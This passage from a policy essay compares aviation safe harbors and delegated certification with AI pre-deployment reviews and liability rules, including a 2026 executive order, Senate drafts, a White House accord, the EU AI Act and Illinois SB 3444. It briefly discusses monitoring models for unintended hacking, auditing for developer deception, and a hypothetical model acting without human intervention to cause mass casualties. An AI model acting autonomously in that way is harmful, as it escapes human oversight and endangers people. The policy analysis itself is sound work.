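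Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, including about $1.8 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to further payments. Federal certification did not protect Boeing from the families' lawsuits the way FDA approval protected Medtronic, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the deaths on the Ethiopian flight.

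The FAA's reputation suffered, but the agency faced little legal risk. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court had ruled that people could not sue the government over the FAA's policy of spot-checking manufacturers' work. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, publicly showing that they no longer trusted its judgement. Delegation had not shifted public blame away from the agency.

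Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, and the inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. The House committee concluded that the rules themselves were at fault, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice within five months. Boeing's representatives kept quiet about anything that no rule required them to report. Much like the banks that sold payment protection insurance, they treated compliance as their whole duty.

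### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, a requirement that would have covered MCAS. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical systems. It must also approve each representative a company selects. Companies may not interfere with representatives' work or stop them from talking to the agency.

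These changes closely address what went wrong, but representatives still work for the manufacturer. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them but had not eliminated those opportunities, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The Act's rules on design would not have prevented this production failure. The inspector general then found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production too, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

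The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue the final certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency said this would free inspectors to watch the production line. It can now also compare whether aircraft certified in Boeing's weeks turn out to have more defects than those certified in the FAA's.

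### A safe harbor for pilots who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake shortly before and narrowly missed the mountain, but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA wanted people to report such near misses but recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA agreed to collect the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

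Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. NASA runs the system and removes their names, while the FAA pays most of the cost. In its slides, NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to learn and to detect weak signals of danger, and distinguishes it from enforcement and whistleblowing.

Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude by mistake. Radar records the error. Six days later she reports it to NASA, which sends back a dated receipt. The FAA can't use her report against her, but it can use the radar record, and two months later it finds that she broke the rules. Because she can show the receipt, she pays no fine and keeps flying, though the violation stays on her record.

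According to slides from NASA (2021), a person who reports a violation to NASA qualifies for the waiver only if she files within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board.

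Because this safe harbor excludes accidents, it takes nothing from victims. If the pilot hits another aircraft, she can still face a penalty and a lawsuit. The system protects people only when their mistakes have done no serious damage, which is also when a report is most useful for preventing an accident.

Pilots often file reports to protect themselves by getting the waiver, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA ASRS Reports*. This self-interest can produce useful information, but it can also produce reports of little value, as with American banks' reports on money laundering. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, puts the total at over 1.5 million reports. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 percent enter the system's database. The large number of reports does less harm than in Takáts's model because NASA's analysts screen them and can send alerts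 about urgent hazards.

Nobody has shown how many accidents the reporting system has prevented. In the two decades to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent. But the system was more than 20 years old when that period began, and airlines also gained better simulators, more reliable engines and equipment that warns crews about mountains and other aircraft. The system has covered the whole country since it opened, so there is no similar group of American pilots without it to compare against. The number of reports doesn't measure its effect, since an increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more.

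The case for the system therefore rests on particular hazards that were fixed after someone reported them. A better test may be possible on the railways, where NASA runs a similar system for reporting close calls. Railway companies have joined it at different times, so researchers could compare each company's accident rate before and after it joined.

Such a system might prevent failures like the one at Lion Air the day before its crash. The captain of that day's flight recorded several warning lights in the maintenance log, but did not record that the crew had needed to cut power to the control that was forcing the nose down. The next crew flew without that information, much as TWA's crew had in 1974.

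### How disclosure sheltered Southwest Airlines

The FAA also has a safe harbor for companies. An airline that discovers it has broken a rule can usually avoid a fine if it promptly tells the agency, stops the violation and agrees on a permanent fix.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 older Boeing 737s. The aircraft had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections came due. The programme's terms required Southwest to ground them until it had inspected them. Southwest told the FAA that the violation had stopped, but flew the aircraft on about 1,450 more flights over the next nine days. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance knew this and accepted the disclosure anyway. He was on friendly terms with the Southwest manager who handled it, a former FAA inspector. When Southwest inspected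 the aircraft, it found cracks in six of them.

Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress, and the House transportation committee held a hearing in April 2008. The FAA had already proposed a $10.2 million fine, which it later settled for $7.5 million. Nobody died, but passengers had flown in cracked aircraft for nine days after both the airline and the regulator knew the inspections were overdue.

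This safe harbor required the airline to stop the violation, but the supervisor, the only official who checked that condition, chose not to enforce it, so the airline only had to file a document. He may have wanted to spare the airline embarrassment or to avoid questions about why his own office had missed the lapse. Either way, the disclosure protected the people who already knew about the problem and kept it hidden from everyone else until two employees bypassed him.

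### Ending lawsuits over old aircraft

American sales of small private and business aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building aircraft since around 1930, and injured people could sue them over any aircraft they had made. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The protection doesn't cover a manufacturer that concealed a defect from the FAA, and people injured on the ground can still sue.

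When a law removes a manufacturer's liability, the manufacturer has less reason to be careful and its customers have more, so a change in accidents is hard to interpret. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 as a natural experiment to isolate the customers' response, since manufacturers had designed the affected aircraft at least 18 years earlier. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

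Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper gives the fullest account of their method. They matched the national aircraft register to accident records from 1982 to 2003 and drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft. They tested whether accidents among aircraft over 18 years old fell after 1994 relative to those among younger aircraft. Their model controlled for the type of aircraft, the year it was built and how risk normally changes with age. The main estimate was a fall of about 11 percent, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 accidents a year per 1,000 aircraft.

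| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over 18, relative to younger ones, before and after 1994 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Aircraft that reached 18 after 1994 | 12% lower | Yes |
| Aircraft aged 17 and aircraft aged 19 | About 15% lower | No |
| An imaginary law in 1987 | Slightly higher | No |

The comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft is the most convincing in principle, because such aircraft are nearly alike apart from their owners' right to sue, but it is the least precise, because it uses only a small part of the fleet. The imaginary law is a useful check because, if aircraft became safer at 18 for some other reason, the method should have found a fall in 1987 too. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok put the published estimate at 13.6 percent.

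Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Owners retired old aircraft sooner and flew less at night. To measure other habits, the researchers examined accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, because a pilot's precautions should have had little effect on whether they had such an accident. After the Act, the pilots of older aircraft in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the aircraft inspected within the past year.

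The study measures accidents per registered aircraft, so some of the gain may have come from less flying rather than safer flying. Flying less reduces accidents, but owners also get less use from their aircraft. The evidence on how pilots flew is also limited. The working paper found a surprisingly large drop of two-thirds in night flying, but the survey it used had only two or three years of data after the Act.

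The size of the effect on serious harm is uncertain too. The working paper's estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year is doubtful because it assumes that deaths fell in proportion to all accidents, when only minor accidents fell. Pilots already had an overwhelming reason to avoid fatal crashes, so one would expect the right to sue to matter more for minor ones. Owners who could no longer sue may also have had less reason to report minor damage. Tabarrok's summary of the published version describes a decline in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, which is easier to reconcile with fewer deaths.

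Lawsuits may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old aircraft in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, cutting sales of new aircraft by 90 percent. They calculate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Part of this argument depends on lawsuits having caused the collapse in sales, and lawyers warned at the time against ignoring other causes. Sales did recover after the Act. *General Aviation*, a 2001 report by Congress's audit office, found that manufacturing recovered sharply and flying recovered to a lesser extent.

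The Act also took rights from passengers, who can't inspect an engine or decide whether to fly at night. They can still sue a careless pilot or owner, who may have far less money than Cessna. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the law, even though their own members would lose the right to sue, because they worried that the manufacturers would leave the industry. The wish of companies to escape blame therefore can't be the only explanation for this safe harbor.

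### Why some protections worked better than others

Pilots who report to NASA are telling an organisation that neither employs nor punishes them. Boeing's representatives took their concerns to colleagues who had a schedule to meet, and Southwest made its disclosure to an official who had reason to keep it quiet. In both failures, somebody knew about the danger in time, but the information did not reach anyone both able and willing to act on it. The most useful parts of the 2020 reform are therefore probably the duty to disclose and the representatives' right to talk to the FAA.

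A limit on liability is also easier to justify when the protected party can no longer reduce the risk. By 1994, Cessna could do little about the design of an aircraft it had sold in 1970, while the owner could inspect it, fly it less or retire it. Protecting Cessna put the cost of accidents on people who could still prevent some of them. Boeing controlled the design of MCAS and was still changing it a year before certification. An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers is in the same position as Boeing and Wyeth, so an 18-year limit on its liability would be much harder to justify. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download has less control over existing copies, although it could have foreseen that when it chose to publish.

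The pilots' waiver also excludes cases of serious harm and deliberate violations. Because of these limits, the public gives up little by offering it, even if it prevents few accidents, and an AI law that offered relief for incident reports could copy them. Copying the FAA's delegation would be riskier. A developer's employees may well be the best people to test its model on a government's behalf, but they would need direct access to officials who understood the tests, and their pay and promotion could not depend on the launch date.

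## Drafting records of AI pre-deployment reviews and sign-offs

Boeing's emails and minutes showed why its employees described MCAS as they did. Nobody has published comparable files for AI rules, so the best evidence of motive comes from comparing drafts and checking who complained before a change. The texts of the rules are better evidence of who decides whether to release a model, who can refuse and who has to answer for a mistake.

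| Text | Who decides on a release? | Can anyone outside the company refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developer | No | Signed June 2, 2026; framework finished in August, still unpublished on September 9 |
| Draft by Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Developer, unless the government blocks it | Yes, but the company can go to court | Talks at a standstill on September 29 |
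| Senator Warner's bill | Developer, after giving a federal board 45 days' access | Possibly, since the board could enforce standards | Failed on the Senate floor on September 29 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer, unless the government blocks it | Yes, above a high threshold of harm | Anthropic was lobbying for it in October |
| White House accord | Developer | No | Signed September 29; voluntary |
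| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Company selling the system, usually after assessing it itself | Rarely before sale, but authorities can act afterwards | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages |

American bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

### An executive order with a secret threshold

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together.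 The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model, and the review is designed to look only for dangers from hacking.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The disclaimer grants agencies no new power but leaves intact any they have under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban on imposing such a requirement described in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. After a disaster, officials could therefore be asked why they had not stopped the model by other means.

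On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Five weeks later, 28 organisations, including the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish it. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could favour them and help them capture their regulators. They also wanted Congress to see it before writing its own law.

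In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for funding. Agencies would keep the final decision. Developers have a different complaint, that they can decline to share a model but can't contest its classification. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

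There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret, but they apply much more to the test questions and scores than to the review procedure. The tests may reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it fears, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The organisations that signed the letter accept that the government may have to withhold parts of the framework. Publishing how long a review takes, who signs the result and whether the developer must reply would not help hackers.

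### Who would answer for a bad release?

If the company in the hospital case had taken part in such a review, the decision to release the model would still have been its own, so it would probably attract most of the blame. Whether officials shared that blame would depend on facts that the public might never learn. The NSA might have put the model below its threshold, in which case the mistake would be a classified judgement. Government testers might have examined the model and missed the flaw, or found it and warned the company. Outsiders could not tell which of these had happened, while officials could declassify a warning that the company had ignored and keep secret a test that had missed the flaw. The company could reply that the government had seen the model before its release only if the terms of the review allowed it.

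Naming one official also makes it harder to shift blame. When several departments share a decision, each can blame the others, but here only the NSA director can decide which models are covered. A drafter who only wanted to spread blame would not have given that decision to one person. Secrecy removes much of this advantage, because only people who can see the director's decisions can hold the director accountable for them. Members of Congress with security clearances could still ask about those decisions.

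The order also includes a clause that bars people from suing the government for failing to carry it out. Presidents routinely put the same clause in executive orders on many subjects, so it is not evidence that this order's drafters wanted to avoid blame.

### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier version of the order would have asked for 90 days' access. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Defense One reported that the rejection followed industry complaints about overregulation. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the earlier version, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

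The sequence of complaint, rejection and revision fits lobbying and fear of foreign competition much better than blame avoidance. Companies got what they had asked for, and the people who made the change gave a reason that matches it. A government afraid of blame might also prefer a short review, since its testers could later say they had too little time. Public statements can be incomplete, but Trump and Sacks openly took credit for a weaker review, which would be odd for politicians whose main worry was being blamed for a dangerous release.

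Blame may better explain why there was an order at all. In January 2025, Trump had rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in the old one. The Democratic senator Mark Warner told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. An administration that had cancelled one set of safeguards would look especially bad if a model helped criminals attack a hospital. But the administration had also learned that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, which would alarm any government.

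The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that build the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own industry, as happens with American stockbrokers. This one would have given officials somebody else to blame after an accident. The stall is therefore slight evidence against blame avoidance as the main motive, although the order could have stalled for many reasons.

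Internal papers could reveal more about officials' motives. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials met almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards. A memo in which officials warned that a 90-day review would make the government responsible for any flaw it missed would be strong evidence of blame avoidance. Notes showing that they discussed only release dates and China would support Sacks's account.

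### A power to block, with courts behind it

The proposal under negotiation in the Senate in September went much further. Its text was not public, and Courtney Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) relies on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another source familiar with the talks. Rozen reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care that required them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

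If officials could block models, they would become answerable for the ones they let through, as the FDA is for drugs, and the senators would be a step further from blame. As with other delegation to experts, that alone is weak evidence that the senators meant to avoid blame.

The role of the courts determines who makes the decision in practice. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a release, the judge would have the final say on every disputed model, and an agency that lost could blame the court. If the government could block a release first and the company had to sue, the agency would be responsible for the decision from the start. Whether the model can be sold during the lawsuit is just as important. A model kept off the market for six months may be out of date by the time the company wins, while one that stays on sale for those months may already have caused the harm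 the government wanted to prevent. In any future bill, these two provisions are worth checking before the statement of principles.

On September 29, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to a bill from Warner that he thought gave too much power to a new safety board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Bennett and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, report that the bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Distrust of agencies explains Cruz's position more simply than blame avoidance does, though judges would be convenient to blame. His record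 on less closely watched industries could test this explanation.

Warner had asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. Cruz objected, so no other senator had to vote for or against it. This is a good example of what Weaver calls limiting the agenda, at least in its effect. But Warner must have expected an objection, and may have wanted to put the Republicans on record. A public request that is bound to fail lets its sponsor claim credit and leaves the other side with the blame.

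Part of the proposal that Cruz was negotiating would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Blame avoidance explains this poorly. Congress could share the blame for an accident with California or Illinois if it left state laws in place, but if it overrode them and a disaster followed, critics would say it had removed existing protections. Developers have an obvious interest in answering to one regulator instead of fifty, and Cruz has complained of a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Earlier drafts of the override, with the dates of companies' comments on it, would be the most useful documents here.

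The talks had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that there would be no committee action before the November election. Weaver expected fear of blame to produce stalemate, and Cruz had already cancelled one committee session in the summer, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. But the senators also disagreed about substance. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts, while her colleague Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to do the testing. That disagreement could have stalled the talks even if none of the senators feared voters.

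### What Anthropic asked Congress for

In October, Anthropic was lobbying for a bill under which the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence. These details come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, based on reporting by Politico. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had been making to lawmakers since June.

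The government could not have used this power on the evidence of the hospital attack alone, which killed two people. It might have done so if it had foreseen a hundred such attacks, but only if the bill allowed officials to add separate incidents together. Whether officials can combine incidents could matter more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 victims, because many small harms can exceed one catastrophe. Still, a high threshold limits false refusals and keeps a small staff focused on the few models that could do enormous damage.

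Anthropic's choice of a high threshold suggests that it wanted to limit the government's power to catastrophic cases, either because it thinks those are the cases that matter or because it wants to keep releasing models on schedule. A developer that drafted its own regulation mainly to avoid blame would have reason to ask for a low threshold, because the government would then examine more of its releases and share responsibility for more of them. The developer could tell a court or a reporter that a registered evaluator had assessed the model and that the government had chosen not to block it. With a high threshold, most releases remain the company's own decision.

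Anthropic may also want its competitors to bear costs that it already bears. Its public statements aren't enough to distinguish this motive from concern for safety, since a company would say much the same in either case. Its behaviour in negotiations would be better evidence. If senators offered a stricter review that applied equally to everyone, a company worried mainly about safety should accept it, while one worried about its schedule should not. Any protection from lawsuits in the bill, which the next section discusses, would also strengthen the suspicion that Anthropic was trying to avoid blame.

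### An accord drafted by a signatory

On September 29, the day Warner's bill failed, Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. The accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking they were not meant to do. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

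Before 2008, banks had a similar structure called the three lines of defence, made up of managers, then risk and compliance staff, then internal auditors. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It had blurred responsibility, and staff in the later lines had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The accord improves on this in one way, because its final layer is a board committee, which outranks the people who build the models. But outsiders can't make the committee act, and the public can't see what it receives.

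The accord includes the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which a president could quote after an accident to explain why the government was not at fault. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), so the sentence alone doesn't show that the White House wanted it for that purpose. A company has little to gain from accepting responsibility in writing unless it gets something in return, which in this case was most likely freedom from regulation. On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson pointed to the industry's statement of principles while declining to commit to any legislation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves".

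The drafts that Zuckerberg and the White House exchanged would show who added the sentence on responsibility. If Zuckerberg wrote it, companies were probably offering to take the blame in exchange for being left alone, whereas if White House staff did, the government was more likely protecting itself. It would also help to know why Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, since they may have objected to the responsibility, the audits or something unrelated. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board with real authority would take back some of the responsibility that the accord gives to companies.

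### Who signs inside the company

Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific about who decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together and had to inform the board and a separate trust before going ahead. Companies revise these documents often, so the arrangements may change from one model to the next.

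These arrangements avoid one problem described in the interviews with AI professionals, in which someone is formally responsible but has no power to intervene. A chief executive can stop a launch, but also answers to investors for the launch date, and nobody outside the company can refuse the launch. An advisory group may protect the chief executive from blame, since "the safety team recommended it" is a good excuse. It may also make a warning harder to ignore, because a rejected recommendation leaves a record that a court could later demand. The most useful evidence would be how often the chief executive overruled the group, and whether the group had recommended launch or delay in those cases. If recommendations to delay were almost never followed, that would suggest the group serves more to protect the chief executive from blame.

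Outside audits could provide a check on these decisions if they go deep enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so a company could commission an independent audit that no one would expect to detect deception.

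Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. They note that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that depend on confidential access. To prevent this, they propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, using standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for company accounts after Enron. Each finding would expire when the model or its safeguards changed enough to undermine it. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain business from an audit requirement, but these particular proposals would make such work harder and more exposed to criticism.

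Legislators who only wanted to look active would have little reason to include such details. They could require an audit but let the developer choose the auditor, define the task and keep the report. State bills on third-party audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, are worth reading closely on these points, especially their amendments. If legislators delete a duty to publish findings because it would reveal security weaknesses, they should be willing to let a regulator see the full report instead. If they reject that too, it is more likely that somebody wanted the appearance of an audit without its results.

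### Self-assessment in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Before putting such software on the market, a company must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The company then assesses its own compliance and accepts responsibility for it by signing an EU declaration of conformity. In most of the areas the Act lists as high-risk, systems don't need outside approval. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which sometimes need approval from a notified body like those that approve stents.

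The company can better protect itself by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This gives it a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If the standard omits an important test, the company can defend itself by saying that it followed the standard, and blame shifts towards the little-known committee that wrote it. The standard can still reduce harm, since a small company may not know how to test for bias without a written method.

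Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, must instead assess and reduce the largest risks themselves and report to the European Commission. The Commission can evaluate a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. European officials therefore have a power to act that Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide, but no model needs their approval before its release.

This division of labour protects officials from blame for individual approvals, but they did not invent it for AI. Since the 1980s, European law has let makers of many ordinary products declare their own compliance and rely on harmonised standards. The drafters also wrote in the Act's preamble that outside assessment should be limited, at least at first, because certifiers had too little experience with AI. That reason will become less convincing if certifiers gain experience and lawmakers still don't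 extend outside assessment.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, examine how companies might obey the Act without serving its purpose. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and count only conduct that is lawful, defeats the law's intent and saves the company money. They sort it by what the company tries to escape:

- **The whole Act.** A company might add a human reviewer and argue that its program only gives advice and so isn't autonomous enough to count as an AI system. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk may be as great as before.
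- **Particular duties, through an exemption.** A company might present a commercial project as scientific research. Japan used a similar exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
- **A stricter category.** A company might design a product to fall just outside the high-risk class, as Chrysler designed a car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing such things in response to the Act, which was still new, so they argued from other industries. They also attribute the behaviour to cost, citing estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 or add up to 17 percent to development costs. But saving money can conflict with avoiding blame. A company that escapes the Act altogether saves the expense, but after an accident it has no declaration or standard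 to show a court. A company that fears blame more than cost may therefore comply even when it could escape the Act.

The clearest change between drafts concerns systems in a high-risk area that their makers consider harmless. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system in a listed area counted as high-risk. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to let companies opt out by notifying an authority, which would have three months to object. Under the final law, a company documents its own reasons and registers the system, and authorities see the reasons only if they ask. An authority that had received a notice and not objected would have shared the blame for a wrongly exempted system, so officials had a motive to drop the notices. They also had reason to expect more notices than their staff could read. The negotiators' working papers could help to show which concern mattered. Governments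 worried about workload should have been open to a longer deadline or a larger budget, whereas those worried about blame would have opposed the notices even with enough staff.

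## Drafting records of AI safe harbors and liability rules

Even if developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, legislators still have to decide who is liable if it causes harm. Illinois has the fullest public record on this question. In 2026, its Senate received one bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes and another that would have barred them from releasing a model too likely to cause one. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides, and the text of both bills is public.

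### What SB 3444 would have protected

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444 on February 4, 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It applied only to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

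A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report when it released the model.

The shield would not have covered the hospital attack, in which a gang directed the model and two people died, so the families could still have sued. But if the model had acted alone and killed a hundred people, the developer might have owed nothing. If courts awarded $5 million for each victim, a negligent developer would owe $495 million for 99 victims and nothing for 100. Liability usually grows with the damage, so a rule that removes it once the damage becomes catastrophic needs a special justification.

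None of the conditions depended on how safe the model was. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, its thresholds for dangerous abilities and the actions it "may take" if a model reached a threshold. It also had to state "whether and how" the developer used outside assessors, so a developer could have stated that it used none. The transparency report had to summarise the results, but no result disqualified a model. A developer that wrote a lenient protocol and followed it could have gained the same protection as a competitor with a strict one.

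A developer that promised a test in its protocol and skipped it would have lost the shield, but the duty to follow the protocol applied only "prior to the release". The protocol had to explain how the developer would watch for harm after release, but a developer that failed to do so would apparently have kept its protection. A developer could also have skipped both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

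Recklessness generally means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, so the shield would have covered developers that were merely careless. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. The standard could also have discouraged testing, because a developer that found a serious danger and released the model anyway would have given victims evidence of recklessness. A developer that tested lightly might have found nothing to report. The British bankers who "donned the blindfolds" had a similar incentive not to look for risks.

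A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's requirements for general AI models or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agency had to be able to test the developer's models and publish information about the results, but the models did not have to pass. Complying with another state's similar law also counted, so obeying California's law, which itself gives developers no protection from lawsuits, might have protected them in Illinois.

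### OpenAI's support and retreat

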